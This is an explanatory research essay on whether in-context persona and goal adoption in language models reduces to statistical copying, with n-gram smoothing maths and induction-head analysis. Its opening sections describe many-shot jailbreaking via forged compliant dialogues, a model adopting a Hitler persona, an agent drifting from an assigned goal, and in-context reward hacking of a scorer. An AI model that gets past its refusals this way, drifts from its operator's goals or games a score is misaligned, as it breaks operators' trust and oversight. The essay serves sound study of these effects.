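# How much of in-context persona and goal adoption is statistical copying?

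## What would it mean for a persona to be only copied from the context?

In-context learning is a change in a language model's predictions caused by text in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numerical values set in training). It lets a user teach a model a new format or task with a few examples. A prompt can also change a model's manner and goals. Enough of the right text can make a polite assistant insulting or divert an automated agent from the job its operator gave it. It is an open question how much of such a change requires the model to infer a character or a goal, and how much could come from a mechanism that only counts patterns in the prompt and repeats them.

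In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled the prompt of Claude 2.0, an early Anthropic model, with harmless questions, each followed by an insulting answer, and then added one more harmless question. Given enough of these examples, or "shots", the model insulted the asker almost every time.

One explanation is that the model continued a pattern in which every answer opened with abuse. The other is that the model inferred from those answers that the speaker was hostile and would be rude about the next question too. Both explanations predict the insult, but their predictions differ when the next question calls for an answer that shares no wording with the prompt, because a model that only copies would then have nothing to copy. The way the hostile text is presented also matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same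 harmful answers had very different effects on how models answered unrelated questions, depending on whether they appeared as example exchanges or as documents to consult.

### Where a chatbot's character comes from

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in books, news, code and forum conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that to accurately continue a story in which a man secretly competes with an ex-colleague for a job, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. A pre-trained model can therefore continue text in many voices.

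Developers then narrow the range in post-training by training the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, so that the assistant replies the way they want. This gives the model a default persona, a stable set of traits, values and style that its answers express. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this "AI Assistant" as a helpful, honest and harmless character, and its measurements suggest that post-training ties models to it only loosely.

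Marks and his co-authors go further, proposing that a chatbot's reply is, roughly, the model's prediction of what the Assistant would say. Each training example shifts that prediction by changing what sort of character the Assistant appears to be. If the same idea applies to prompts, a hostile answer in the assistant's turn is evidence about the Assistant's character. They say they are unsure how complete this account is.

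The hostile prompt is possible for two reasons. A chat model receives a conversation as one stretch of text, with markers showing who speaks, and a developer with direct access to the model can write the assistant's past turns as well as the user's. The context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once, has also grown. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) put it at about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023. By April 2024, some models could take a million tokens or more, enough for several long novels or hundreds of forged exchanges.

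### Four effects

Many-shot jailbreaking overcomes a model's refusals by filling its prompt with examples of compliance. Anthropic describes a made-up dialogue, up to 256 exchanges long in its tests, in which an assistant readily answers dangerous requests. The attacker's real request comes after the dialogue.

In-context persona adoption occurs when a model takes on a character that the prompt suggests, sometimes without naming it. In February 2026, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, reported that a model given a few harmless biographical facts about Hitler, in question-and-answer form, began to give his name as its own and to answer unrelated questions in more troubling ways.

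Persona drift is a gradual departure from an assigned character as the context grows, and goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned objective. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots stick to instructions such as always replying in French. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) told a simulated fund manager to cut its portfolio's carbon emissions, then sent it emails pressing for profit.

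In-context reward hacking occurs when a model exploits a flawed score or feedback signal during use. *COBALT* (2026) stresses that this requires no update to the model's parameters. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), the same model writes an essay and scores it under a different prompt, and the hacking is visible when the score diverges from human readers' ratings.

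### Five rungs of explanation

Suppose a prompt contains ten questions with hostile answers and ends with "How long should I boil an egg?", and the model replies rudely. At least five explanations could fit, and they can be ordered so that each requires more of the model than the one before.

The simplest form of copying is verbatim. Suppose eight of the ten answers in the context began "What a stupid question", and the new reply so far is "What a". A mechanism that finds the same words earlier in the context and repeats what followed them will produce "stupid" next, without representing hostility. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified components that do this, called induction heads, which work on random tokens as well as on English.

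Smoothed copying gives some probability to words the prompt has not yet shown. If eight answers opened with "What" and two with "Even", a bare count gives those words 80% and 20% and every other opening zero, while smoothing leaves some chance of a reply beginning "Surely". Smoothing also makes replies change more slowly as examples accumulate. If training has left a strong expectation of polite openings, it takes many hostile ones to outweigh it, so a gradual shift in tone does not prove that the model is inferring a character. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that the induction circuit can do this kind of smoothing.

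In soft matching, similar earlier contexts contribute to the prediction along with identical ones. One of the ten questions asked how long to cook rice, and its answer began "Even a child knows". The question about eggs is more like the rice question than like a question about tax returns, so the rice answer gets extra weight and the egg reply also begins "Even a child knows". Olsson and colleagues proposed that this "fuzzy" matching accounts for most in-context learning in large models, though their causal evidence came from small ones.

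Whether soft matching counts as copying depends on how similarity is measured. Comparing words or topics is consistent with copying, but a measure that treats two texts as similar because the same sort of person would write both already includes persona inference. A test of the copying explanation therefore has to fix the similarity measure beforehand and exclude character traits from it.

In task inference, the model identifies the task that the examples demonstrate. Here the reply makes a joke about eggs at the asker's expense, using none of the wording of the ten earlier answers, and then gives the correct boiling time. The model has in effect extracted a rule, "answer correctly, with an insult that fits the subject", and applied it to new material. Such a rule can stay narrow. It doesn't cover how the model should respond when someone asks whether to send condolences to a colleague.

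Inferring a persona or an incentive does reach that far. A model that has taken the ten answers as evidence of a contemptuous speaker would probably advise against the condolences, perhaps without insulting anybody. The prompts of Berczi and colleagues illustrate this kind of inference well, because a birthplace or a taste in music contains no opinion to copy into an answer about ruling the world. For an agent, the equivalent case is a scorer that happens to favour long essays. An agent that pads its next essay because longer essays seem to score higher has inferred an incentive, whereas one that reuses a sentence from its last high-scoring draft may only have copied.

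None of this requires the model to believe that it is the character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that historical personas built up in the prompt changed what models asserted but barely moved an internal measure of what they represent as true. The researchers who ran the Hitler experiment also conceded, in a reply to a reader, that their effect is largely role-play. But a model playing a part still has to work out which part it is playing, which is all persona inference means here.

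Neighbouring rungs often produce the same text, so they are hard to tell apart from the outside. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) points out that, on ordinary tasks, a model can reach the same answer by reusing a similar example or by combining information from across the prompt. A correct answer therefore shows that the context helped, but not how.

### Two senses of "reducible"

An effect can be reducible to copying in two senses. In the behavioural sense, a simple copier would have made the same predictions as the model. In the mechanistic sense, the model makes those predictions by copying.

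The behavioural sense calls for a copying baseline, a predictor that has access to the context only through counts of matching token patterns and of what followed them. To make the comparison fair, the baseline starts from the model's own probabilities without the examples. Researchers then score a chosen response by its negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives it, in units called nats. Lower means more likely. The share of the gain that copying can match is

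share = (NLL without examples − NLL of the baseline with examples) ÷ (NLL without examples − NLL of the model with examples)

In a hypothetical case, the model gives a certain hostile reply an NLL of 6 nats without examples (a probability of about 0.25%). With the examples, the NLL falls to 2 nats (13.5%), a gain of 4 nats. The copying baseline reaches 3 nats (5%) with the same examples, a gain of 3 nats. Copying's share of the gain is therefore 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

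The share depends on whether the gains are in logarithms or plain probability. In plain probability, the model rose by about 13 percentage points and the baseline by under 5, which would put the share near 36% instead of 75%. Logarithms are the more natural scale because the probabilities of a reply's tokens multiply, so their logarithms add, and a researcher can see which words the gain came from. In the invented case, the baseline's entire gain of 3 nats might come from a stock opening such as "What a stupid question", and the 75% share would then mostly describe that opening.

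The share can also fall outside the range from zero to one. Post-training may make a model less likely to follow a pattern that a naive copier would follow at once. If the baseline gained 5 nats and the model gained 4, the share would be 125%. When the model has gained almost nothing, the ratio is unstable and is best not used.

*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) compared transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with simpler predictors that received only n-gram statistics of the context (an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens), and found that their predictions were close on artificial languages. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, instead built n-gram rules from the training data, which matched a model's top prediction 79% of the time on a set of simple stories and 68% on Wikipedia. The share of the gain is meant to isolate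 what the prompt changed, whereas this kind of agreement is informative only about prediction in general.

A high share has one serious weakness as evidence. The baseline's score depends on the text and on the model's starting probabilities, and not at all on how the model handles the examples. Three invented models could all show the 4-nat gain, face the same 3-nat baseline, and differ completely inside:

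| What produces the model's gain | Model's gain | Baseline's gain | Gain left with copying disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying gives 3 nats, task inference adds 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Copying or persona inference could each give 3 alone; together they give 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Persona inference gives everything | 4 | 3 | 4 |

All three have a share of 75%. In the middle row the two mechanisms are redundant, since each can produce most of the effect without the other. A baseline built on persona inference would also score 75% there, and the two shares would add up to 150%, so shares can't be read as parts of a whole. A low share is easier to interpret, because it means that copying of the kind the baseline performs is not enough to produce the effect.

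The last column is the mechanistic test, in which a researcher disables the copying circuits and measures the gain again to see whether it has disappeared. Olsson and colleagues did this to small models by knocking out induction heads while the models ran. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) intervenes during training instead. It leaves out of the training objective any token that a model could predict by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens, so training rewards copying less.

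Disabling circuits has its own pitfalls. It can damage predictions unrelated to the examples, so the gain has to be measured from the altered model's own NLL without examples. Redundancy also hides causes here, but in the other direction. In the middle row, copying is at work, yet removing it reduces the gain by only 1 of the 4 nats. Nor does a large drop in the gain prove that the effect was mere copying, because a copying head may have other functions. Olsson's team observed some of the same heads apparently taking part in much more abstract pattern completion, and disabling such a head removes both functions.

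## What can be predicted by counting words in the context?

A copying baseline needs a rule for turning counts into probabilities. The simplest one is the n-gram model, which predicts the next word from what followed the last n−1 words on earlier occasions. A bigram model uses one previous word and a trigram model uses two. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the mathematics to 1913, when Andrei Markov used 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* to calculate how likely a vowel was, given the one or two letters before it.

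Engineers normally collect the counts from millions of words of text, but the copying baseline collects them from the prompt, so a short prompt can show how it works. Suppose a user asks when the post office opens, and the assistant replies "what a stupid question". The user then talks of painting the front door green (the assistant replies "what a stupid idea"), asks whether Lisbon is in Spain ("what a silly question") and proposes a picnic ("not a bright idea"). To keep the arithmetic short, we count only the assistant's 16 words and treat the start of each answer as the context for its first word.

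### Raw frequencies and their two faults

The obvious estimate is a relative frequency:

P(w | h) = N(h, w) ÷ N(h)

Here h is the context, N(h, w) is the number of times the word w immediately followed h, and N(h) is the number of times any word did. The word "a" occurs four times and "stupid" follows it twice, so P(stupid | a) is 50%. Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood estimate, because no other set of bigram probabilities would make the observed text more probable.

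Multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For "what a stupid idea", that is 3/4 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 19%. The same model gives 6% to "not a stupid question", a kind reply that the assistant never wrote. Each pair of adjacent words in that reply occurs somewhere in the dialogue, and a bigram model predicts each word only from the one before it, so "not" no longer affects its predictions by the time it reaches "stupid".

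A longer context fixes that. The only word that follows "not a" is "bright", so a trigram model rules out the kind answer. But the first problem with raw counting is that long contexts rarely recur. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the whole web is too small to give good counts for entire sentences. In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, Goodman (2001) tried n-grams of up to 20 words on as many as 284 million words of business news, and the gains had levelled off by five to seven words. A prompt is far smaller than that corpus. If the context includes the user's latest message, the toy dialogue contains no earlier match, so N(h) is zero and the formula is undefined.

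The second fault is that anything unseen gets probability zero. "Silly" occurred once, before "question", so P(idea | silly) is 0/1. The natural answer "what a silly idea" then has probability zero and an infinite NLL. Zeros are common even among related words. Jurafsky and Martin give the pair counts for eight such words, including "eat", "lunch" and "food", in 9,332 sentences addressed to a restaurant-information system, and half of the 64 possible pairs never occur.

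### Smoothing

The crudest form of smoothing adds a constant k to every count:

P(w | h) = [N(h, w) + k] ÷ [N(h) + kV]

V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose it is 20, counting the eight different words in the answers and twelve others, including "lovely" and "ridiculous". With k = 1, the probability of "idea" after "silly" rises from zero to 1/21, about 5%. But the probability of "question" falls from 100% to under 10%, because the 19 words that never followed "silly" now share most of the total. The same thing happens with real text. In the restaurant queries, adding one to each count cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 66% to 26%. A smaller k changes the probabilities less, but *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1998) still describes the method as performing rather poorly.

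Part of the trouble is that it treats all unseen words alike. After "silly" it gives "idea", which the assistant used twice, no more than "lovely", which the assistant never used. Jelinek–Mercer interpolation draws on a shorter context, h′, where there is more evidence:

P(w | h) = λ × F(w | h) + (1 − λ) × P(w | h′)

F is the raw frequency and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. For a bigram model, the shorter context h′ is empty, so P(w | h′) is the word's overall frequency. "Idea" makes up 2 of the 16 words, so with λ = 0.5 it gets 6.3% after "silly". Chen and Goodman note that λ should be high for a context that occurs thousands of times and low for one that occurs once. They also warn against tuning λ on the text that supplied the counts, because the best value on that text is always 1.

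Backoff consults the shorter context only when it has to:

P(w | h) = F\*(w | h) if w has followed h, and otherwise β(h) × P(w | h′)

F\* is the frequency after a discount, and β(h) scales the rest so that everything adds up to 1. The best-known version, Katz smoothing, takes its discounts from a result by I. J. Good, which reserves for unseen events a probability equal to the share of observations that are so far the only one of their kind. Eight of the toy dialogue's 16 word pairs (counting the start of an answer as a word) occur exactly once, so about half of the pairs in further answers should be new.

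Absolute discounting subtracts the same amount D from every count above zero and spreads the proceeds by means of the shorter context:

P(w | h) = max[N(h, w) − D, 0] ÷ N(h) + [D × T(h) ÷ N(h)] × P(w | h′)

T(h) is the number of different words that have followed h. After "silly", a discount of half a count happens to give the same probabilities as interpolation with λ = 0.5, but the two methods diverge as the counts grow. If "silly question" had occurred 100 times, a fixed λ of 0.5 would still reassign half the probability, while the discount would reassign only 0.5%.

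Kneser–Ney smoothing keeps the discount but replaces P(w | h′), the shorter-context probability, with the number of different words that w has followed, divided by the number of different pairs in the text. "What" occurs three times in the dialogue and "idea" twice, so methods that use overall frequency make "what" the likelier word after "silly", even though it appears only at the start of an answer. Chen and Goodman give the example of "Francisco", which may be frequent in a text but follow only "San". The dialogue has 11 different pairs, in which "idea" has followed two words ("stupid" and "bright") and "what" has followed one (the start of an answer). Their estimates are therefore 2/11 and 1/11, which correctly ranks "idea" higher.

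| Probability of the next word after "silly" | "question" | "idea" | "what" | "lovely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Add 1 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Add 0.1 | 36.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Jelinek–Mercer, λ = 0.5 | 56.3% | 6.3% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Backoff, discount 0.5 | 50.0% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Absolute discounting, D = 0.5 | 56.3% | 6.3% | 9.4% | 0% |
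| Kneser–Ney, D = 0.5 | 59.1% | 9.1% | 4.5% | 0% |

The estimates for "lovely" stay at zero however short the context, because the word never appears in the dialogue. Practical versions avoid this by mixing in a final distribution, usually one that gives every word in the vocabulary equal probability.

The choice of smoothing method affects how much copying appears to explain. Chen and Goodman compared the main methods on several collections of text, and a variant of Kneser–Ney with separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more consistently performed best. Jelinek–Mercer did better than Katz on small training sets and worse on large ones. Smoothing matters a good deal for a prompt, which is a tiny training set where most counts are one or two. If an add-one baseline explains little of an effect, that is better evidence that add-one smoothing is inadequate than that copying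 plays a small part.

### Counting over the current document only

In 1988, Kuhn built something close to a copying baseline for speech recognition. In *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words*, he proposed that a recently used word is much more likely to come up again soon than its overall frequency suggests. He kept a "cache" of the last 200 words for each part of speech and took a weighted average of its word frequencies and those of a fixed model. When the next word was a common noun, it was already in the noun cache about 26% of the time. Giving the cache a weight of 0.2 made the nouns in his test texts 2.3 times as probable on average, but a weight of 0.9 made them less probable than the fixed model alone did.

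Three years later, Jelinek, Merialdo and colleagues, in *A Dynamic Language Model for Speech Recognition*, extended the cache to pairs and triples of words:

P(w | h) = λ × P(w | h, from the cache) + (1 − λ) × P(w | h, from the fixed model)

They tested it on documents that staff at an insurance company had dictated. A cache of 1,000 words already contained the next word 83% of the time. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, fell from 262 to 202. Since the logarithm of perplexity is the average NLL per word, this is a gain of 0.26 nats per word. Single-word counts alone produced half of that gain. In a separate test on dictated memos and electronic mail, the cache cut recognition errors by about 6% in the first 100 words of a document and by 24% after the first 500.

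The copying baseline uses this formula but replaces the fixed model with a modern language model run without the examples. This also removes the zeros for "lovely", because the language model gives every token a nonzero probability. The cache gains show how much repetition alone can improve prediction.

Later caches moved towards soft matching, in which contexts need only be similar. The cache in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016) stores a neural network's internal states along with the words that followed them, and gives more probability to words that followed states similar to the current one. These states may also encode who seems to be speaking, so the cache's predictions could depend partly on persona inference.

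### Why counting is already a kind of inference

Adding imaginary counts to real ones looks like a trick, but it is what Bayes' rule recommends under a particular assumption about the text. Take a single context h and suppose that each word w has some fixed but unknown probability θ(w) of coming next. Before any examples, let the beliefs about these probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to the product, over all words, of

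θ(w)^(A × p0(w) − 1)

p0(w) is the best guess for word w before any evidence, and A says how firmly to hold that guess. If each word then turns up N(h, w) times after h, the probability of those observations is proportional to the product of

θ(w)^N(h, w)

Bayes' rule multiplies the two. The exponents add, so the result is another Dirichlet distribution, with N(h, w) + A × p0(w) where A × p0(w) stood before. The probability that the next word is w is the average of θ(w) under these updated beliefs. For a Dirichlet distribution, that average is the word's own number divided by the sum over all words:

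P(w | h) = [N(h, w) + A × p0(w)] ÷ [N(h) + A]

A therefore acts as the total number of imaginary observations, or pseudo-counts, which are divided among the words in proportion to p0. If p0 is the same for all V words and A = kV, each word gets k pseudo-counts, which is add-constant smoothing. Jurafsky and Martin trace the k = 1 case to a rule Laplace published in 1812.

The same formula is also a weighted average of the observed frequency and the prior guess, with weight N(h) ÷ [N(h) + A] on the frequency. This is Jelinek–Mercer interpolation with a λ that increases with N(h). MacKay and Peto (1995) looked for the probabilistic model behind interpolation and arrived at a hierarchy of Dirichlet priors, in which what is known about all contexts together informs the guess for each one.

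Calling in-context learning "Bayesian" does not settle whether it is copying. A model that counts words and a model that infers a persona can both update by Bayes' rule, but they have different kinds of hypotheses. The counter's hypotheses are about how often words follow a given context. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* notes that when the priors for different contexts are independent, observing one context gives no information about any other. A hierarchy of priors, of the kind used for smoothing, connects contexts only through shared wording or overall word frequency. Neither version has a hypothesis such as "this speaker is contemptuous", which would change predictions in many differently worded contexts at once.

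The derivation also assumes that the θ(w) stay fixed, so the order of the examples makes no difference. Ten polite answers followed by ten rude ones give the same counts as the reverse order. A cache with a limited window relaxes this assumption a little by dropping old words.

### From one example to a thousand

Suppose a model would open 1% of its answers in a certain hostile way (p0 = 0.01) and A = 10. If all n examples in the prompt open that way, the formula becomes (n + 0.1) ÷ (n + 10).

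| Examples (n) | Probability of the hostile opening | NLL in nats | A ÷ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 4.61 | |
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.094 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

Counting alone makes a behaviour that was rare at the start about as likely as not after ten examples and close to certain after a thousand. The toy dialogue is a less extreme case, with three of its four answers opening with "what". With the same prior, the probability that the next answer also opens with "what" is 3.1 ÷ 14, or 22%.

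For large n, the NLL falls in a very regular way. The probability that the hostile opening does not occur is A(1 − p0) ÷ (n + A), and for a small number x, −ln(1 − x) is almost exactly x. With p0 small and n much larger than A, this gives

NLL ≈ A ÷ n

Ten times as many examples reduce the NLL to a tenth. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, which appears as a straight line with a slope of −1 on a log-log plot. An answer with several copied tokens follows the same law if each token's context recurs in every example, because the answer's NLL is the sum of its tokens' NLLs, and a sum of terms of the form A ÷ n also has that form.

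At small n the curve is flatter. Between 1 and 10 examples the NLL falls by a factor of 3.4 instead of 10, and a straight line through the points at 1 and 100 would have an exponent of about 0.7. An exponent below 1 in a real experiment therefore doesn't rule out counting, especially if the prompts were short (the section on many-shot jailbreaking covers the measured curves). Inconsistent examples also flatten the curve. If one answer in ten breaks the pattern, the probability can't exceed 90%, and the NLL levels off at about 0.1.

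The two parts of the prior have very different effects. If training made the hostile opening a hundred times rarer, lowering p0 to 0.0001 and leaving A at 10, the NLL without examples would double to 9.2 nats, but the probability after ten examples would only fall from 50.5% to 50.0%. Raising A from 10 to 100 and keeping p0 at its original value would cut the probability after ten examples to 10%. After the first few examples, the behaviour's initial probability, p0, hardly affects a counter's predictions, while the strength of the prior, A, still matters.

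Fitting A can also create false confidence in the formula, because some value of A will reproduce any single probability between p0 and 1. A match is evidence for the formula only if A was set on other prompts, or if one value of A fits the whole curve.

### What counting cannot do

If a word has never followed the context, its count is zero and the formula lowers its probability from p0(w) to A × p0(w) ÷ [N(h) + A]. The probability of every unseen word shrinks by the same factor. After "what a", which occurs three times in the dialogue, that factor is 10/13, so if "lovely" and "ridiculous" both began at 5%, both end at 3.8%. A human reader of the same dialogue would now expect "ridiculous" far more than "lovely". If a language model's probabilities also shift toward "ridiculous", counts of what followed "what a" cannot be the reason. Counts for shorter contexts cannot explain the shift either,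 because neither word occurs anywhere in the dialogue.

A transfer test relies on this by using answers that share no wording with the context. If it scores whole replies, it has to exclude shared openings as well as shared insults. Copying raises the chance of opening with "what" from 1% to 22%, then slightly lowers the chance of "ridiculous" after "what a". The whole reply "what a ridiculous plan" still becomes many times more probable, even though neither "ridiculous" nor "plan" appears in the context.

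Counting also ignores similarities between words. In Goodman's example, a text that contains "party on Monday" and "party on Wednesday" should make "party on Tuesday" more likely. One remedy is to sort words into classes and count the classes. If "silly" and "stupid" share a class, the dialogue provides three continuations instead of one, and the estimated probability of "idea" after "silly" rises to one in three. But the knowledge that the two words are alike doesn't come from the counts in the prompt, so this is already soft matching.

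The value of that knowledge depends on whether similar contexts lead to similar continuations. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (Svete, Borenstein and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers and counting methods on samples from artificial languages in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. In some of the languages, each context had its own arbitrary probabilities, and counting did better. With 16 symbols and contexts of five, its predictions diverged from the true probabilities by 50, against 86 for transformers (lower is better). In other languages, similar contexts had related probabilities. On the largest of these, with 256 symbols and contexts of 11, counting scored 90 and transformers 34, though counting was competitive on the smallest. The learning took place in training and not in a prompt, but the same limitation applies in a prompt. Counting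 treats each context separately, so it can't use the similarities that a speaker's character creates between different contexts.

Counting methods also can't choose between words whose counts tie. Suppose the user's next message is "perhaps I'll learn the tuba" and the reply so far is "what a stupid". In the dialogue, "stupid" came before "question" once and before "idea" once. The longer contexts "a stupid" and "what a stupid" give the same split, and the two words are equally common overall and have followed equally many different words. Every method in the table therefore gives them equal probability. People choose "idea" at once, because the user has proposed something and hasn't asked anything. A language model might also favor "idea" without the examples, but that preference would come from its prior, not from the counts.

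Experimenters can remove the influence of the prior by using arbitrary labels. Suppose a prompt marks five questions "blue" and five proposals "green", always after the word "label", and then presents the remark about the tuba. A counter that matches only the word "label" gives both colours 50%, because each has followed it five times. A counter that matches more of the preceding text finds no match. If a model reliably answers "green", it has either compared the remark with similar earlier messages or inferred the rule.

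## Do language models carry out this kind of counting?

A transformer can compute how often one token follows another in a prompt, even though it contains no table of these counts. Small transformers trained on artificial sequences learn to do this. The evidence is less direct for large models and ordinary text.

### The induction circuit

A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the prompt and revises it in a series of layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives that token and those before it weights that sum to 1, then adds a weighted average of information from them to the current token's vector. The induction circuit combines two heads in different layers.

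*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives the example "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", in which GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, treats "N" and "athan" as separate tokens. The circuit predicts the next token in three steps:

1. At the first "athan", a previous-token head records in the vector that the token before it was "N".
2. At the final "N", an induction head in a later layer compares "N" with the records at earlier positions. The record at "athan" matches, so most of the head's weight goes there.
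3. The induction head copies "athan" from that position, which raises its probability as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because the first "athan" and the final "N" initially have no information in common, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used sequences of random tokens to locate both parts of the circuit in the smallest version of GPT-2. The induction heads were in later layers than the previous-token heads.

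The claim that this circuit drives in-context learning in general goes back to Olsson and colleagues. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's NLL was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. Single-layer models, which cannot build the circuit, never learned much from context.

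After the jump, a model reading the opening of *Harry Potter* was much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that occurs several times in the passage. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", a mistake that copying would produce because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the whole improvement. Olsson's team cautioned that models might learn to combine layers in general at that point, which would make other mechanisms possible too.

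### From one match to a count

When the current token has already occurred several times, an induction head can divide its weight equally among the tokens that followed it. In the toy dialogue, each of the four words after "a" gets a quarter of the weight. Two of those words are "stupid", so "stupid" gets 50% in total, which equals its raw bigram frequency.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) found that training can produce this behaviour. Each training sequence came from a new Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Those probabilities changed with every sequence, so a model had to estimate them from the sequence itself. Two-layer transformers came close to the best possible predictions. Their first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second attended to the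 symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

The models reached this solution in stages. They first gave every symbol the same probability, then used each symbol's overall frequency in the sequence, and then switched quite suddenly to pair frequencies. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, they went on to a trigram stage. Relying on overall frequencies seems to delay learning pair frequencies. Models learned pair counts sooner if they were trained on chains where overall frequencies didn't help, even when the researchers tested them on the original kind of chain.

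Counting was the right method for that task, but *In-Context Language Learning* used artificial languages for which a better method exists. A randomly built machine with 4 to 12 hidden states generates each language, emitting a symbol whenever it moves between states. A model that worked out the states from the 10 to 20 strings in its prompt could predict better than one that only counted short runs of symbols.

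The researchers compared predictions using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that do not overlap.

| Compared with a 12-layer transformer | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Learned reweighting of n-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
| Trigram model with backoff | 0.21 |
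| Baum–Welch algorithm, which estimates the hidden states | 0.31 |
| The language's true probabilities | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions were therefore much closer to those of a counter than to the truth. A two-layer transformer's predictions were even closer to those of a simpler counter, at a distance of 0.20 from a bigram model's and 0.25 from a trigram model's. These figures come from models trained on only 2,500 prompts. With enough training data, transformers predicted the languages more accurately than n-gram models did.

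The closest match, at 0.16, was a small neural network that received the frequencies of symbols overall, after the last symbol, and after the last two symbols. It qualifies as a copying baseline because it had no other information about the prompt. But it had learned from other languages how to turn frequencies into predictions. In these languages, a state's possible next symbols are all equally likely, so the network could learn to attribute uneven counts to chance. Its success means that the counts contain most of the information needed to imitate the transformer, but a fixed smoothing formula might not do as well.

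The transformers' attention patterns also resembled counting. In an eight-layer model, heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous symbol, and a head in layer 5 attended to symbols that had followed the same two symbols earlier in the prompt. The layer 5 head did not appear to favour symbols that came from the same hidden state. But classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could detect whether two positions shared a hidden state, and did so better for transformers than for other kinds of network. The transformers' vectors therefore contained some information about the underlying rule, even though the models' predictions looked mostly like counting.

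### Smoothing inside the circuit

Earlier analyses of the circuit usually assumed that an induction head puts all its weight on exact matches. Under that assumption, the head's output is raw frequencies, with zero for anything unseen. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* analyzes the case where partial matches also receive some weight.

Suppose the context is the last k tokens. In the two-layer transformer that the researchers constructed, the first layer has k heads. One copies the token from one place back, the next from two places back, and so on, so every position ends up with a record of what came before it. The second layer has a single head that compares these records with the current context. Each earlier position scores β₁ if the most recent token matches, β₂ if the one before that matches, and so on. Attention turns the scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by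 the total. The prediction is then

P(w) = [e^κ ÷ V + Σ e^(β_M) × N_M(w)] ÷ [e^κ + Σ e^(β_M) × N_M]

The sum runs over every set M of matching places, including the empty set. β_M is the sum of the βs for the places in M. N_M is the number of earlier positions whose contexts match in exactly those places, and N_M(w) is how many of those positions contain the word w. V is the vocabulary size, and κ is the score of a start token that many models place before every text. Without a start token, the two terms containing κ disappear.

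Suppose the next reply in the toy dialogue begins "not a", and each matching word multiplies a position's weight by 10. "Bright" followed "not a" earlier, so it gets a weight of 100. "Stupid" followed "what a" twice and "silly" followed it once. Only the "a" matches, so these three occurrences get 10 each. The remaining 12 words get 1 each. The total is 142, so the probability of "bright" is 100 ÷ 142, or about 70%.

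| Probability of the next word after "not a" | "bright" | "stupid" | "silly" | "lovely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every position has equal weight (β = 0) | 6.3% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Each matching word multiplies the weight by 10 | 70.4% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Only exact matches have weight | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only exact matches, plus a start token worth one match | 52.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

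With β at zero, the circuit reproduces each word's overall frequency, and with a very large β it becomes a raw trigram model. At intermediate values, it mixes contexts of different lengths, much as Jelinek–Mercer interpolation does. If all the βs are equal, the share for matches in i places is proportional to (e^β − 1)^i × K_i, where K_i is the number of such matches. In the second row of the table, two-word matches get 57% of the mixture, one-word matches 32%, and overall frequency 11%.

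Jelinek–Mercer interpolation fixes these shares in advance, whereas the circuit's shares depend on the prompt. If the assistant had said "not a bright idea" ten times, the share for two-word matches would rise to 76%. If it had never said "not a", that share would be zero and the circuit would use the shorter matches instead, as in backoff. The circuit also uses matches with gaps, such as when two contexts share the older word but not the latest one.

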